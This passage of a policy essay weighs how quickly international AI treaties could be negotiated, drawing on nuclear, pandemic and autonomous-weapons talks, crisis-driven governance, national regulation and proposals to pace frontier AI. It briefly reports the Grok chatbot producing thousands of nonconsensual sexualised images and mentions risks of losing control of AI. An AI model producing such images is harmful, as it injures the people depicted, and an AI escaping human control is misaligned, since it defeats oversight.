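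Exemptions made the convention easier to accept. It does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also mostly excludes research on systems not yet in use. Each government can apply the convention's obligations directly to private companies or take other measures to reach the same aims. A treaty against catastrophic risk could hardly copy these exemptions, because a dangerous system might come from a military project or cause harm in a laboratory before release.

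Even with the exemptions, the convention was slow to take effect. By September 2025, more than three years after the talks began and a year after it opened for signature, none of its signatories had ratified it, so it bound nobody. Fast drafting is therefore not enough on its own, and in 1986 the ease of joining also made a large difference.

Talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, have moved far more slowly. Parties to a UN treaty on conventional weapons agreed to discuss them in November 2013. Governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing rules on 21 November 2026, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), but they have not decided whether the rules will be binding. The United States proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also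 resisted binding rules. The forum works by consensus, so a single military power can delay everyone else.

The three faster texts were drafted within existing institutions and built on earlier material. They also left the strongest powers free to do most of what they wanted. None contained anything like the exchange of pathogens for vaccines that has delayed the Pandemic Agreement. The talks on autonomous weapons also took place within an existing institution, but the leading armed forces were asked to give up weapons they were developing.

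This is discouraging for an AI treaty that would limit training, because its central rule would resemble a ban on autonomous weapons more than a duty to notify. An agreement about incidents, emergency contacts or a common format for reports would be much closer to the agreements that were negotiated quickly, and governments could probably finish one in a year or two.

Powerful states have occasionally accepted limits on themselves just as fast. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain settled the text of the Partial Test Ban Treaty in less than two weeks in July 1963. They had been discussing a complete ban since 1958 but could not agree on inspections to detect underground explosions. Leaving out underground tests made a deal possible, because each side could detect the remaining tests from outside the other's territory. AI negotiators could also limit what a first treaty covers,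 for example by starting with the largest data centres and leaving research on algorithms for later.

### Would a crisis make governments act faster?

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in the Chatham House research paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that a crisis could lead to global coordination on AI. In their view, the United States has no incentive to constrain the many large AI companies it hosts, and rivals cannot trust each other to limit military uses. A lasting system of rules may therefore emerge only when doing nothing clearly causes more political damage than cooperating.

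The Chatham House paper mentions several forms the crisis could take: AI failures that freeze financial markets, autonomous weapons that cross a "red line" and force a deadly response, and model failures that expose how little control people have. Resistance to change might collapse in such a crisis.

Even a major disaster may not produce a treaty quickly. The WHO estimated that COVID-19 caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, and governments still have no finished pandemic treaty. The pandemic persuaded them to open talks, but it also left poorer countries with a grievance about vaccines, which made the talks harder. An AI disaster could create a similar grievance if, for example, a system built in one country did most of its damage in others.

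The Chatham House paper partly anticipates this objection. It includes COVID-19 among its case studies and describes the response as "improvised", in contrast to the "networked" response to WannaCry, a 2017 ransomware attack (Chatham House). It observes that crises more often put existing mechanisms to use than create new ones. It therefore recommends that governments prepare "off-the-shelf" treaties, diplomatic back-channels and technical exchanges between experts before a crisis begins (Chatham House).

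The dates of the two earlier crises support that advice. In 1986 the IAEA's guidelines were a year old, and governments adopted a treaty within five months. In 2003 the WHO had regulations that everyone agreed were outdated, and revising them took two years. In 2020 it had no draft of a pandemic treaty. Talks opened almost two years after the outbreak, and the first full draft appeared fourteen months later. Three cases cannot prove the point, and the Pandemic Agreement was much broader than the nuclear convention. Still, a prepared text would have saved time while leaders were paying attention.

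Relying on a crisis has two other weaknesses. Governments tend to write rules for the disaster they have just had, so a market crash caused by AI might lead to better financial regulation but no rules on loss of control. More seriously, a treaty meant to prevent a catastrophe has failed if the catastrophe has to come first. The case for waiting depends on an early warning frightening enough to change policy but small enough to recover from, which nobody can arrange.

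Governments need not wait. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026), by one of the paper's co-authors, proposes that Britain use its G20 presidency to seek global guardrails against losing control of AI, with the support of the United States and China. The G20 would at least be smaller than the AI summits. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026), published before the New Delhi summit of February 2026, called that event too crowded to produce a meaningful agreement. Indian officials expected about 250,000 people to attend.

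### National rules first, or an early and narrow treaty?

People can draw two opposite conclusions from the slow pandemic talks. One is that treaties are the wrong tool for a technology that changes as quickly as AI, so governments should rely on national laws and voluntary commitments. The other is that AI treaty talks must begin soon and cover very little.

National authorities can act faster than any treaty body. In December 2025 the chatbot Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began producing thousands of sexualised images of people without their consent, as Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* recounts. Within weeks, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked the chatbot and British regulators had opened an investigation. National laws also have to come before a treaty for some purposes, such as making companies report incidents to their governments.

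But a national authority can block a product at home without affecting how a developer abroad trains its next model. A government may also hesitate to impose costly limits on its own companies while foreign rivals face none. According to Just Security, however, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, thinks international agreement on AI is now rational for every country, as it was for nuclear risks.

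Competition limits voluntary measures as well. Anthropic gave METR unusual access to assess how much AI was accelerating the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but other governments would have to take them largely on trust. An international inspectorate with secure access would be meant to solve that problem.

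The case for starting early and staying narrow has better support in the history of treaties, but the talks on autonomous weapons are a large exception. Governments began the talks in 2013, long before such weapons were common, and limited them to one kind of technology, yet they had no text thirteen years later. An early start helps when states broadly want the same rule and need time to write it, but much less when powerful states do not want the rule at all.

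UN Secretary-General António Guterres has set the most ambitious timetable so far. In November 2026 he asked governments to draw up a framework for AI risks within twelve months, with all countries included, and warned that humanity needs international oversight to keep control of the technology (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). Even a year is long for AI, because at a doubling time of 4.3 months, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow about sevenfold.

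A year is very short for a diplomatic negotiation. Only one treaty in the table above, the nuclear notification convention, took less time. The word "framework" could cover a political declaration or a narrow agreement on incidents, either of which would be possible by November 2027. A treaty with inspections and training limits almost certainly could not be finished by then. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to hold governments to the deadline.

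Whether a treaty could keep up depends heavily on how soon dangerous systems arrive. If talks began in January 2027 and took as long as those on the Pandemic Agreement and its annex, they would end in June 2032. That would be early enough if the worst risks were a decade away, but about five years too late if the forecast by Lifland and colleagues is right. In that case, only international measures that a few governments could agree on within months could help, and most of the protection would have to come from national rules.

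Governments do not know which of these timelines they face, so they have a reason to pursue both courses at once. They would lose little by drafting a notification agreement now, even if a crisis never comes. National reporting laws would be useful with or without a treaty and would give negotiators tested definitions to copy.

### Slowing AI to give governments time

Another response to the mismatch is to slow the technology. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he outlined US legislation that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers could use a much stronger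 model to help build the next one.

A 90-day wait would give evaluators time to test a model, but it would be too short to negotiate a treaty. Even the convention after Chernobyl took five months. Repeated waits would slow development, though. A company that built a much stronger model every six months would go through almost eleven generations in 65 months, or about seven if it waited three months after each.

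A general slowdown in AI progress would have a larger effect. If the doubling time rose from 4.3 months to 8.6, task length would grow about 190-fold in 65 months, compared with 35,000-fold at the faster rate. Halving the speed of progress has the same effect as halving the length of the negotiation, because in both cases task length doubles half as many times before the treaty is ready.

The pause in the largest training runs that Scher and colleagues propose would give institutions much more time. But governments would need an international agreement to get the pause, and they want it partly because such agreements take so long. A small group of states could reach a first deal more quickly, or the United States could begin with its own law. That law could cause American companies to lose ground to foreign competitors, so how long it survived would depend partly on how large a lead the American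 companies had.

A slowdown might also remove the pressure to finish the treaty. Governments that felt safe during a pause in AI development might feel as little urgency as wealthy countries have felt about the PABS annex. A fixed end date for the pause would keep some pressure on them, but a government that expected to gain from the next round of training could wait for that date.
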